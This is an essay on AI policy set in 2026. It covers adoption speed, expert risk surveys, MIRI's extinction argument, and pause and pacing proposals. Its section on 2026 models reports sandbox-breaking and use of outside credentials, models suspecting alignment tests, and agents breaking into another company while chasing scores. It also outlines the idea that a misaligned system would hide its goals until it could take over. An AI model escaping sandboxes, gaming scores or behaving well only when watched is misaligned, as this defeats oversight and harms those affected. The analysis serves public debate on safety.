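American politics is an early test of whether people still have the power to respond. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against the governing party.

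But majority support among voters does not guarantee a law. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so it would need the support of 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be hard at today's level of concern, though he thinks narrower measures, such as protecting AI models from Chinese theft, could win large majorities in both parties.

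These obstacles have little to do with AI. The filibuster and the veto frustrated majorities long before chatbots existed. Voters still have power, because a president who blocks a popular law can lose the next election for it, but using that power may take several years.

### Fast invention and slow adoption

Adaptation that takes several years may be fast enough if AI changes society slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools under human control, and argue that AI can remain one too without drastic policies. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. In the version published in their newsletter,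 *AI Snake Oil*, they add that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a technology and adopting it. Researchers first develop a method, such as a language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as coding assistants, and early users try them out. Organisations rebuild themselves around the new tool only after that, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last stage to take decades. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners realised that power could go anywhere in the building and reorganised their factories and worker training around the assembly line.

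Narayanan defended this view in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*. He now says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. His team tested AI models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent that scores 70% may do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, so a company can give it those tasks and have people do the rest. Or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, so someone has to check all its work.

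Narayanan said in the keynote that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, but within months AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. His argument about obstacles outside the laboratory has held up better. A more capable model does not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow thousands of patients for years. Predictions that ignore such obstacles also have a poor record. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk remembers a now-famous figure in Silicon Valley pointing at a field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

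### Coding more and releasing little more

Software is a good place to test the theory, because programmers took up AI early. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. If this pace continued for a year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

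MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Narayanan's explanation is that writing code was only ever about a third of the job. Somebody also has to decide what to build, then test it, fit it into the customer's systems and answer for it when it breaks. Suppose that AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else alone. The time needed for a release becomes

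2/3 + (1/3) ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.79

of what it was, so the same team can release about 27% more software. This is very close to the 30% in the study, though partly by luck, since coding activity is not the same as speed and 180% was the top of a range. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only half.

The delay could end if AI also sped up the other two-thirds of the work. By the same arithmetic, making that work 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by the full 180%. Narayanan expects people to keep doing this work, because it is hard to specify and someone has to be accountable for it. METR's results give some reason to doubt this, because a model that can complete a week-long project must make many of the decisions along the way.

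### Which clock a response has to beat

The dispute about pace is partly about what is doubling. If a harm doubles every *d* months and the response takes *T* months, the harm will have grown by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

by the time the response arrives. Take a law that needs three years. If the harm grows with adoption, and adoption doubles every two years, it will be 2.8 times as large when the law takes effect. If the harm grows as fast as METR's time horizons, it will be about 1,000 times as large. Legislators can catch up in the first case but have little hope in the second. Time horizons measure ability rather than damage, so the second figure is not a forecast, but it shows how much depends on adoption staying slow.

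Ordinary adaptation will not be enough for some harms. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by AI as Normal Technology in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because criminals, unlike companies, do not have to reorganise before using AI in a cyberattack. The danger then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. They recommend making society more resilient to attacks, whatever their source. Governments could pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

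They prefer resilience to extraordinary intervention, which they define a little differently from the test used here. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the usual democratic process. Resilience does none of these things to any great degree, and it has a precedent. When computer worms let teenagers bring down major websites, the response was better software and rewards for reporting flaws, with no restrictions on who could own a computer.

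However, they admit that governments have done little of this work. It needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute version of the essay, they blame decades of accumulating veto points for making the American government bad at both. They conclude that officials must get better at ordinary policymaking or be forced into harsher and less effective measures. Their claim is therefore that ordinary adaptation could be enough if governments did it much better than they do now, which is weaker than claiming that it will be enough.

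Narayanan makes another exception for AI that builds its own successors without people. In a September 2026 note, he argues that people remain in control of AI development because the process still needs them at many points, and that fully automated self-improvement could remove this protection. He considers fully automated self-improvement a better target for regulation than a model's size or ability. OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely.

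Another METR study, of Anthropic, offers some evidence of how close this is. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron*, in Hyperdimensional, quotes the study's finding that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Sceptics reply that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public report and that its spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. Some economists also find that each step forward in AI now costs more than the last, which would slow a feedback loop.

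A government ban on fully automated self-improvement now would come before any harm had occurred, require AI companies to give up a possible advantage, and work only if rival countries adopted it too. Those are the three features of an extraordinary intervention. So even the best-known defender of the normal-technology view supports regulating something that ordinary regulation might not be able to control.

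### How fast a school can act

Small institutions can move much faster than national ones. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* in Education Week.

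New York had acted even faster in January 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT on school networks about five weeks after the chatbot's release. It lifted the block that May after officials decided they had overreacted. The city has imposed a rule, dropped it and imposed another in less than four years, which is the kind of adaptation optimists expect.

Schools could do this because teachers could see students handing in work they had not written, and the district already controlled its classrooms. It did not need other districts or countries to do the same. But a school board has no power over what students use at home, or over whether employers will want to hire them when they graduate. The case shows that people can respond quickly to a local harm they can see, but it gives little reason to expect the same response to harms that arise from competition between companies or countries.

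### What people can and cannot undo

A school can quickly lift a ban, but a developer cannot recall an AI model after publishing the files needed to run it, because anyone can copy them and nobody knows where all the copies are. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also gives the company more power.

Most decisions fall somewhere in between and get harder to reverse as people build on them. Jedlička gives the example of British railways, which used tracks of different widths until Parliament set a standard for most new lines in 1846. The Great Western Railway had laid many miles of wider track by then and did not finish converting it until 1892. Conversion remained possible, but every new mile of track and every locomotive made it more expensive. As their experienced staff retire, firms that replace their beginners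 with AI face a similar problem.

Governments can also make mistakes, and some are hard to reverse. The United States tried for years to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that the federal surveillance that grew in response to dynamite bombings kept expanding. The risk of lasting mistakes is therefore a reason to be careful about emergency powers as well as AI.

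The premise about irreversible harm matters more than the others. A society that notices a reversible harm late and responds slowly can still recover, as countries did with leaded petrol. It could not recover from extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

### The Industrial Revolution as a test

Optimists often point out that people have adapted to every earlier technology. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and finds that societies eventually adjusted to them all through new norms and institutions. He suggests that AI will fit this pattern if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, but may break it if the changes overwhelm them within months.

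Some societies can "absorb" a change that devastates others. One of Makrehchi's examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. European states and markets absorbed it, but most of the Indigenous population of the Americas died, and the Aztec and Inca empires fell. Jedlička warns against survivorship bias in arguments of this kind, since we cannot hear from the societies that failed to adapt.

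The Industrial Revolution is a fairer test because Britain's institutions survived it and its people ended up much richer. But they waited a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the delay "Engels' pause", after Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Allen's figures for Britain are these:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
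|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the 120 years, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold, so wages had nearly caught up by 1900. But someone born in 1780 was 60 before wages began to catch up. Some groups did far worse than average. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century, and most of them never recovered. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, estimate that wages started to rise earlier, which would shorten the delay.

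Reforms helped, but they probably did not close the gap alone. In 1833 Parliament sent inspectors into textile mills, in 1846 it ended the tariffs that kept bread expensive, and in 1847 it limited women and young people to ten hours' factory work a day. Many working men in the towns did not get the vote until 1867, and unions did not gain secure legal status until 1871, decades after wages had begun to catch up. Allen's explanation is mainly economic. High profits paid for more factories and machines until there was enough capital to employ workers productively on a large scale, and employers then had to compete for them.

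That makes the Industrial Revolution a less comforting precedent. Wages rose because the new machines needed people to run them. If AI can do nearly all the work, investors who build more of it will not have to compete for workers, and that competition did most to close the gap in the nineteenth century. Closing it would then depend almost entirely on reform, which the British example suggests can take half a century even when workers are indispensable. If people are still needed for the decisions around each task, as Narayanan expects, competition for workers could raise wages again, perhaps faster than before.

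### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of experts on harm from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 risks was to cause various levels of harm by late 2030. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

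If organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, got the highest estimate, at 21.5%, and competition between developers or states got 16.6%. If governments and companies take pragmatic measures, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. They gave none of the 24 less than 5%.

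The pragmatic scenario is closer to ordinary adaptation, because voters and officials usually respond to new problems. The experts therefore expected ordinary responses to help but still leave considerable danger. But a $100 billion loss is about the cost of one very destructive hurricane, so many of these catastrophes would not come close to ending human influence. The risks also overlap so much that a single attack could count under several of them, so it would be a mistake to combine their probabilities as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks with a 10% chance each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely.

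*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those contacted responded, 2,778 in all. Their median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 5%, and the mean was about 16%. About two-thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

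These answers are well below the probability of more than one half that the pessimistic claim needs. But the researchers were forecasting what would actually happen, and some may have given low figures because they expected governments to intervene. They also answered before most of the progress described here. The wording made a large difference too. Other participants were asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The broader question already covered those disasters, so their probability should have been no higher, but the median answer was higher, at 10%.

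## Proposals to stop or slow AI development

MIRI estimates that extinction is more than 90% likely without an aggressive policy response, far above the 5% median in Grace's survey. Most of that gap comes from different expectations about systems that nobody has built yet. The most drastic proposals depend on MIRI's argument, and people who accept only part of it tend to support milder measures.

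### Why MIRI expects extinction

The argument has four premises: superintelligence is near, developers cannot reliably set its goals, most goals it might have are incompatible with human survival, and it would win a conflict with humans.

MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. It sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. If superintelligence took fifty years to arrive, the rest of MIRI's argument would still apply, but researchers would have longer to find an answer.

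The second premise concerns how developers make AI. They adjust a huge network of numbers until its behaviour scores well, without choosing the goals that produce that behaviour. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured only reproduction but produced people with a taste for sugar. That taste led them to good food until somebody invented sweets. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Developers would therefore have to get the goals right the first time they built a system that strong.

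The third premise is that a system with almost any long-term goal would benefit from more energy and materials and would want to avoid interference. It could come into conflict with people without hating them, because they use the same resources and might switch it off or build a rival to it. MIRI also rejects the idea that people would survive by trading with the system, just as nobody kept trading with horses once cars could do their work more cheaply.

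For the fourth premise, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do. They would do about 200 years of thinking each week. Experiments would slow them down, but they could plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe.

Once someone has built a superintelligence, MIRI's conclusion depends on the last three premises all being true. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 97% for extinction to be 90% likely, or about 79% for it to be more likely than not. Someone who gave two of them a probability of 97% but the claim about goals only 50% would put the probability of extinction at about 47%.

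That makes the claim about goals worth challenging. MIRI says that training a tiger not to eat you doesn't make it care whether you live. In a blog reply, Bayesian Investor suggests that training a dog is a slightly better comparison, because dogs have a much better record of staying loyal in new situations, but doesn't claim that this is enough for safety. Dogs were also bred for thousands of years, and breeders could try again when a dog turned out badly.

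### What the models of 2026 show

Developers have become better at removing particular kinds of bad behaviour. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Such a large improvement would be a little surprising if training could only hide bad goals in a more capable model.

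However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

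A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and the 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same thought in ordinary work. If it suspects a test nearly all the time, it may behave well nearly all the time. But if it rarely suspects one outside the laboratory, the good results are much weaker evidence of how it behaves there. Looking only at the cases without suspicion doesn't help much, because 1,000 scenarios would include about 40 of them, and at a rate of 3.1% researchers would expect to see about one violation.

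The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July provide evidence for the other side. They were supposed to be isolated, and nobody had told them to attack another company. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This is close to what MIRI predicts, since training had apparently led them to pursue scores in a way their developers did not intend. But they didn't try to seize power, people discovered the break-in, and developers could study what had gone wrong. MIRI's argument is about a system that would leave developers no opportunity to study its failures.

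*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. These employees have seen models that the public hasn't, but they may be worried about hackers as much as runaway AI.

This evidence makes it hard to be 97% sure that developers will fail, because they keep getting better at something that at least resembles the problem. But it doesn't come close to showing that they will succeed, and good test results become weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests.

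### Five proposals

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The leading companies carried on. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety. The 2026 proposals are more detailed, and some come from the people building the systems.

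MIRI wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development until scientists agree that somebody could build superintelligence without destroying humanity, which might take several generations of researchers. Governments would first create an "off switch". They would find out who is developing advanced AI, track the necessary chips and confine the work to a few monitored sites, so they could stop it quickly. MIRI hopes the off switch will appeal to people who don't want a full ban, since it would also help in a smaller emergency, such as AI agents getting stuck in loops and slowing down the internet.

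Under the strict halt in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using models whose files are already public, because nobody could stop them, but could not retrain those models with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) estimates that today's largest training runs use about 10^27 operations, ten thousand times as many.

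Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI development to stop before AGI as well as before superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes limits on the computing used to train and run AI. The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips would set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. AI hardware would report its use to that agency, and countries outside the agreement would have trouble buying the hardware. Developers could still build AI below the limits.

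The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for much less. Its signatories, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they want a way to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, which may explain why so many people at rival companies signed it.

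Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants Congress to require five things:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and the government could block it.
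- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days.
- A government agency would set safety requirements for each level of ability and block models that didn't meet them.

The waiting period is the most original part, and its effect depends on how fast AI development is going. Suppose that each generation of models takes *g* months to build with the help of the one before, and that the law adds a wait of *h* months. If nothing useful happened during the wait, progress would continue at

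*g* / (*g* + *h*)

of its former speed. With six-month generations and a three-month wait, that is two-thirds. If AI became able to build its successor in one month, it would be a quarter. The rule would therefore do little while people still do much of the work, and a great deal if AI started to improve itself very quickly. But companies could go on working with older models during the wait, and the rule limits how often AI can take a step without limiting how large the step is.

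Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work, and delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Anthropic and five other companies had signed in September.

VandeHei and Allen describe a memo in which OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

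The fifth proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

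The bill's definition is much broader than MIRI's. It covers AI that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale qualify.

| Proposal | Who must act | What it restricts | How others would check | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
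| MIRI's halt | Governments worldwide | All progress towards superintelligence | Chip tracking and monitored sites | More capable AI, perhaps for generations |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Chip-making countries first, then others | Computing used to train and run AI | Hardware that reports to an international agency | AGI and anything beyond it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The US government, with other countries | Nothing yet | The letter asks for research on this | Money and effort |
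| Amodei's plan | Congress and frontier companies | Models without adequate safeguards, and early use of new models in AI research | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Some speed and perhaps some of the American lead |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then other countries by treaty | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | A new federal agency | AI that broadly matches people |

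A government could do what the letter asks through an ordinary research budget. The computing limits, like the halt, have all three features of an extraordinary intervention. Amodei's plan is in between, since Congress could pass it without waiting for China. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think this is also its weakness, because the plan would let companies keep moving towards the most dangerous systems.

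### Whether rivals would stop too

No company wants to slow down alone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause, but only if other companies and countries paused too. Countries face the same problem, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, have shown little interest in a pause. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". China's state-run press described Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

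Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. But he also says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not wait two years by itself and still be in front. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports to lengthen the lead. Hot Air doubts this would work, and points to a Chinese model released in November that is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

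The lead could shrink more slowly than these figures suggest. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the files of American models. If Chinese developers rely on copying, a slowdown in America would leave them with less to copy. This would protect the American lead only if they couldn't move ahead by themselves, and nobody outside China knows with much confidence whether they could. Mowshowitz doubts they would push the frontier very far.

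MIRI replies, more radically, that nobody can win the race. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it, China has the same reason to stop as the United States. To test this argument, suppose the American government values a lasting halt at 100, winning the race and surviving at 150, losing it and surviving at 20, and extinction at 0. Let *r* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

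If China has stopped, building superintelligence alone is worth 150 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk of disaster. This beats the halt only if *r* is below one third, so a government that thought the risk was higher would keep the agreement. If China keeps going, joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 85 × (1 − *r*), while staying out is worth 20 × (1 − *r*). Even a government that thought the risk was high would then race, unless it thought racing made disaster much more likely. If the risk were 90% with a race and 50% without one, staying out would be slightly better, at 10 compared with 8.5.

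Persuading governments of the danger would probably not be enough, because they would also need to see that the other side had stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI progress, told Rodriguez in September 2025 that inspectors could miss some chips, as long as they found such a large majority that any secret data centre would be too small to be a serious threat.

Limits on computing also become looser as researchers find better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that progress would continue through data and algorithms if an agreement controlled only computing. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a developer could do within the limit what today takes 32 times that much computing. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed the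 ships to scrap by name. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, however, and the signatories then competed to build them.

Aguirre's agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. The alternative is to ban some kinds of research, which would be far more intrusive. A new algorithm might fit in an email, so it would be harder to detect than a data centre, which is large and uses a lot of electricity.

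### Whether the rules would protect big companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that fixed costs favor large companies. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would go bankrupt.

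Amodei replies that the rules would apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Whether that is true depends on where Congress sets the threshold for a frontier model. The critic in Hot Air says that Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated sample legislation that sets it at 10^25 training operations, about 1% of what the largest models now use. California and New York set it at 10^26. If the critic is right about the draft, Sacks has a good point about that number, and Congress could fix the problem by choosing a higher one. But a higher threshold would also exempt more models that are small, easy to copy and possibly dangerous.

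Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Amodei's plan does allow governments to employ the evaluators directly. Mowshowitz supports audits, but he warns in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company acting in bad faith could produce a risk assessment that met the legal requirements and revealed very little.

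Sacks's other argument is harder to answer. In a September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that their companies were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He added that companies already have a reason to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable products and could sue over a serious cyberattack.

Anthropic has since delayed its next model for at least six weeks without a law requiring it, which shows that he was partly right. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company can wait six weeks and stay at the frontier, but if it waited two years while its rivals carried on, it would fall behind and its caution would protect nobody. Lawsuits would also do little to prevent extinction, because nobody would survive to bring them.

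President Trump says that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", while his adviser Sacks says that the companies want it because it would protect them. Trump and Sacks can't both be right about the same rules, but each could be right about a different proposal. Audits and evaluators might well help Anthropic, which went public in November and has a great deal to gain. MIRI's halt would destroy much of Anthropic's value, so a wish to protect incumbents can't explain why anyone supports it.

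### What a delay would cost

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because of what AI could do for medicine. About ten million people die of cancer each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, an 18-month delay would result in about 1.5 million more deaths.

That is about 0.02% of the world's population. For people alive today alone, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.02 percentage points. A longer halt is harder to justify. On the same assumption, a 50-year halt would lead to 50 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.6 points. If AI would have prevented every death from any cause, around 60 million a year, the halt would have to reduce the risk by about 37 points. MIRI expects a larger reduction than that, so it could still defend the halt, but someone who puts the risk at 5% could do so only by also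 counting future generations.

The comparison also depends on what researchers would do with the time. Amodei's company has some evidence that even a short delay helps. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Those fixes make the next model harder to steal, but they don't show that anyone can control its goals. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution, because too few experts could tell a good answer from a fatal one. On MIRI's view, then, a delay of a year or two would achieve little except to let people live that much longer, whereas Amodei expects most of the benefit to come within that time.

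### Who would control the switch

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A government that could decide which models anyone may train would have great power over companies and, indirectly, over everybody who relied on them. It might use that power for political reasons, blocking models from its rivals and approving models from its friends.

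American officials already have some of this power. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model that officials judged to have similar abilities. A law could make such decisions more predictable. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process when they block models. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development only in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is a useful limit on officials, but MIRI would object that people may not recognise the danger before the catastrophe begins.

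Power would also become concentrated if nobody intervened. Kokotajlo argues that if between one and five companies each run a million copies of their best few systems, about ten minds will decide almost everything. An agency that answered to courts and voters would be easier to remove than those systems. This argument is weaker if the agency's rules exempt government projects. A ban on private superintelligence that left the army free to build one would increase the danger of the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

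How a halt ends also matters. MIRI's proposed halt would end once scientists reached a consensus, although somebody would have to decide when they had. The Sanders and Casar bill would make its ban permanent, and a future Congress could repeal it only while Congress still had real power.

### What more time would do about gradual loss of influence

Most of these proposals aim at AI that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon, but AI could erode people's influence without doing either. Suppose a model never leaves its sandbox, refuses every dangerous request and does an accountant's job perfectly for a tenth of the pay. It would pass all the tests in Amodei's plan, and accountants would still lose their jobs. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* likewise argues that safeguards in general do nothing about job loss or the concentration of power,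 because these come from permitted uses that make money for the companies.

A ban on superintelligence alone would do little about this problem, because it would still allow AGI. Aguirre's limits would do more, since they are meant to stop AGI too. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might also stop AGI because its definition is so broad, whether or not its sponsors intended that.

Even after a complete halt, companies could keep reorganising around existing models for years, and junior hiring might continue to fall. But companies couldn't replace people in jobs that no existing model can do. Those people would keep their wages and the ability to strike, and governments would still need their taxes.

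Aguirre thinks that societies might adapt, but only with much more time. A delay would give workers such as translators and accountants several more years in which they could still afford to campaign and politicians still had a reason to listen. They would have to secure reforms in that time, but the British took half a century to pass the main reforms of the Industrial Revolution, and slower change can make a problem easier to ignore. If a ten-year halt ended before anyone had decided how people without wages would get an income, employers would have the same reasons to replace workers as before, and the computers to replace them would probably be cheaper.

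## Institutional proposals for keeping people in control

If wages disappear, people will need another source of income. The usual suggestion is a basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work. It would repair one of the links that Kulveit and colleagues expect to break, because companies would still have human customers with money to spend. But it would not restore people's power to strike or give the government a reason to need them.

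### What a basic income would cost

A payment of $10 a day comes to $3,650 a year, less than a quarter of the official poverty line for an American living alone. For the world's 8.2 billion people, the annual cost would be

8.2 billion × $10 × 365 ≈ $30 trillion.

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so this would take a quarter of it. Governments now spend a little over a third of world output on everything, including armies, schools and pensions.

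| | Cost of $10 a day for everyone | Share of present output |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.2 trillion | About 4% |
| India | $5.3 trillion | More than 100% |
| World | $30 trillion | About 25% |

India could pay less, since a dollar buys roughly four times as much there as in the United States. But even $2.50 a day would take around 30% of Indian output.

Growth would make the payments much easier to afford. If world output rose tenfold, $30 trillion would be only 2.5% of it. However, if the prices of land and food also rose tenfold, $10 would buy only as much of them as $1 does now. A government could avoid this by promising people a fixed share of output instead of a fixed sum, but the payments would then take a quarter of output however rich the world became.

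A national basic income is mostly an ordinary measure. It would be expensive for taxpayers, but a country can introduce it alone and can wait until people start losing their jobs. A worldwide basic income is extraordinary, because the countries where AI companies make their profits would have to send trillions of dollars abroad every year. Rich countries gave about $210 billion in official aid in 2024, less than 1% of what the worldwide payment would cost.

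### Taxing AI

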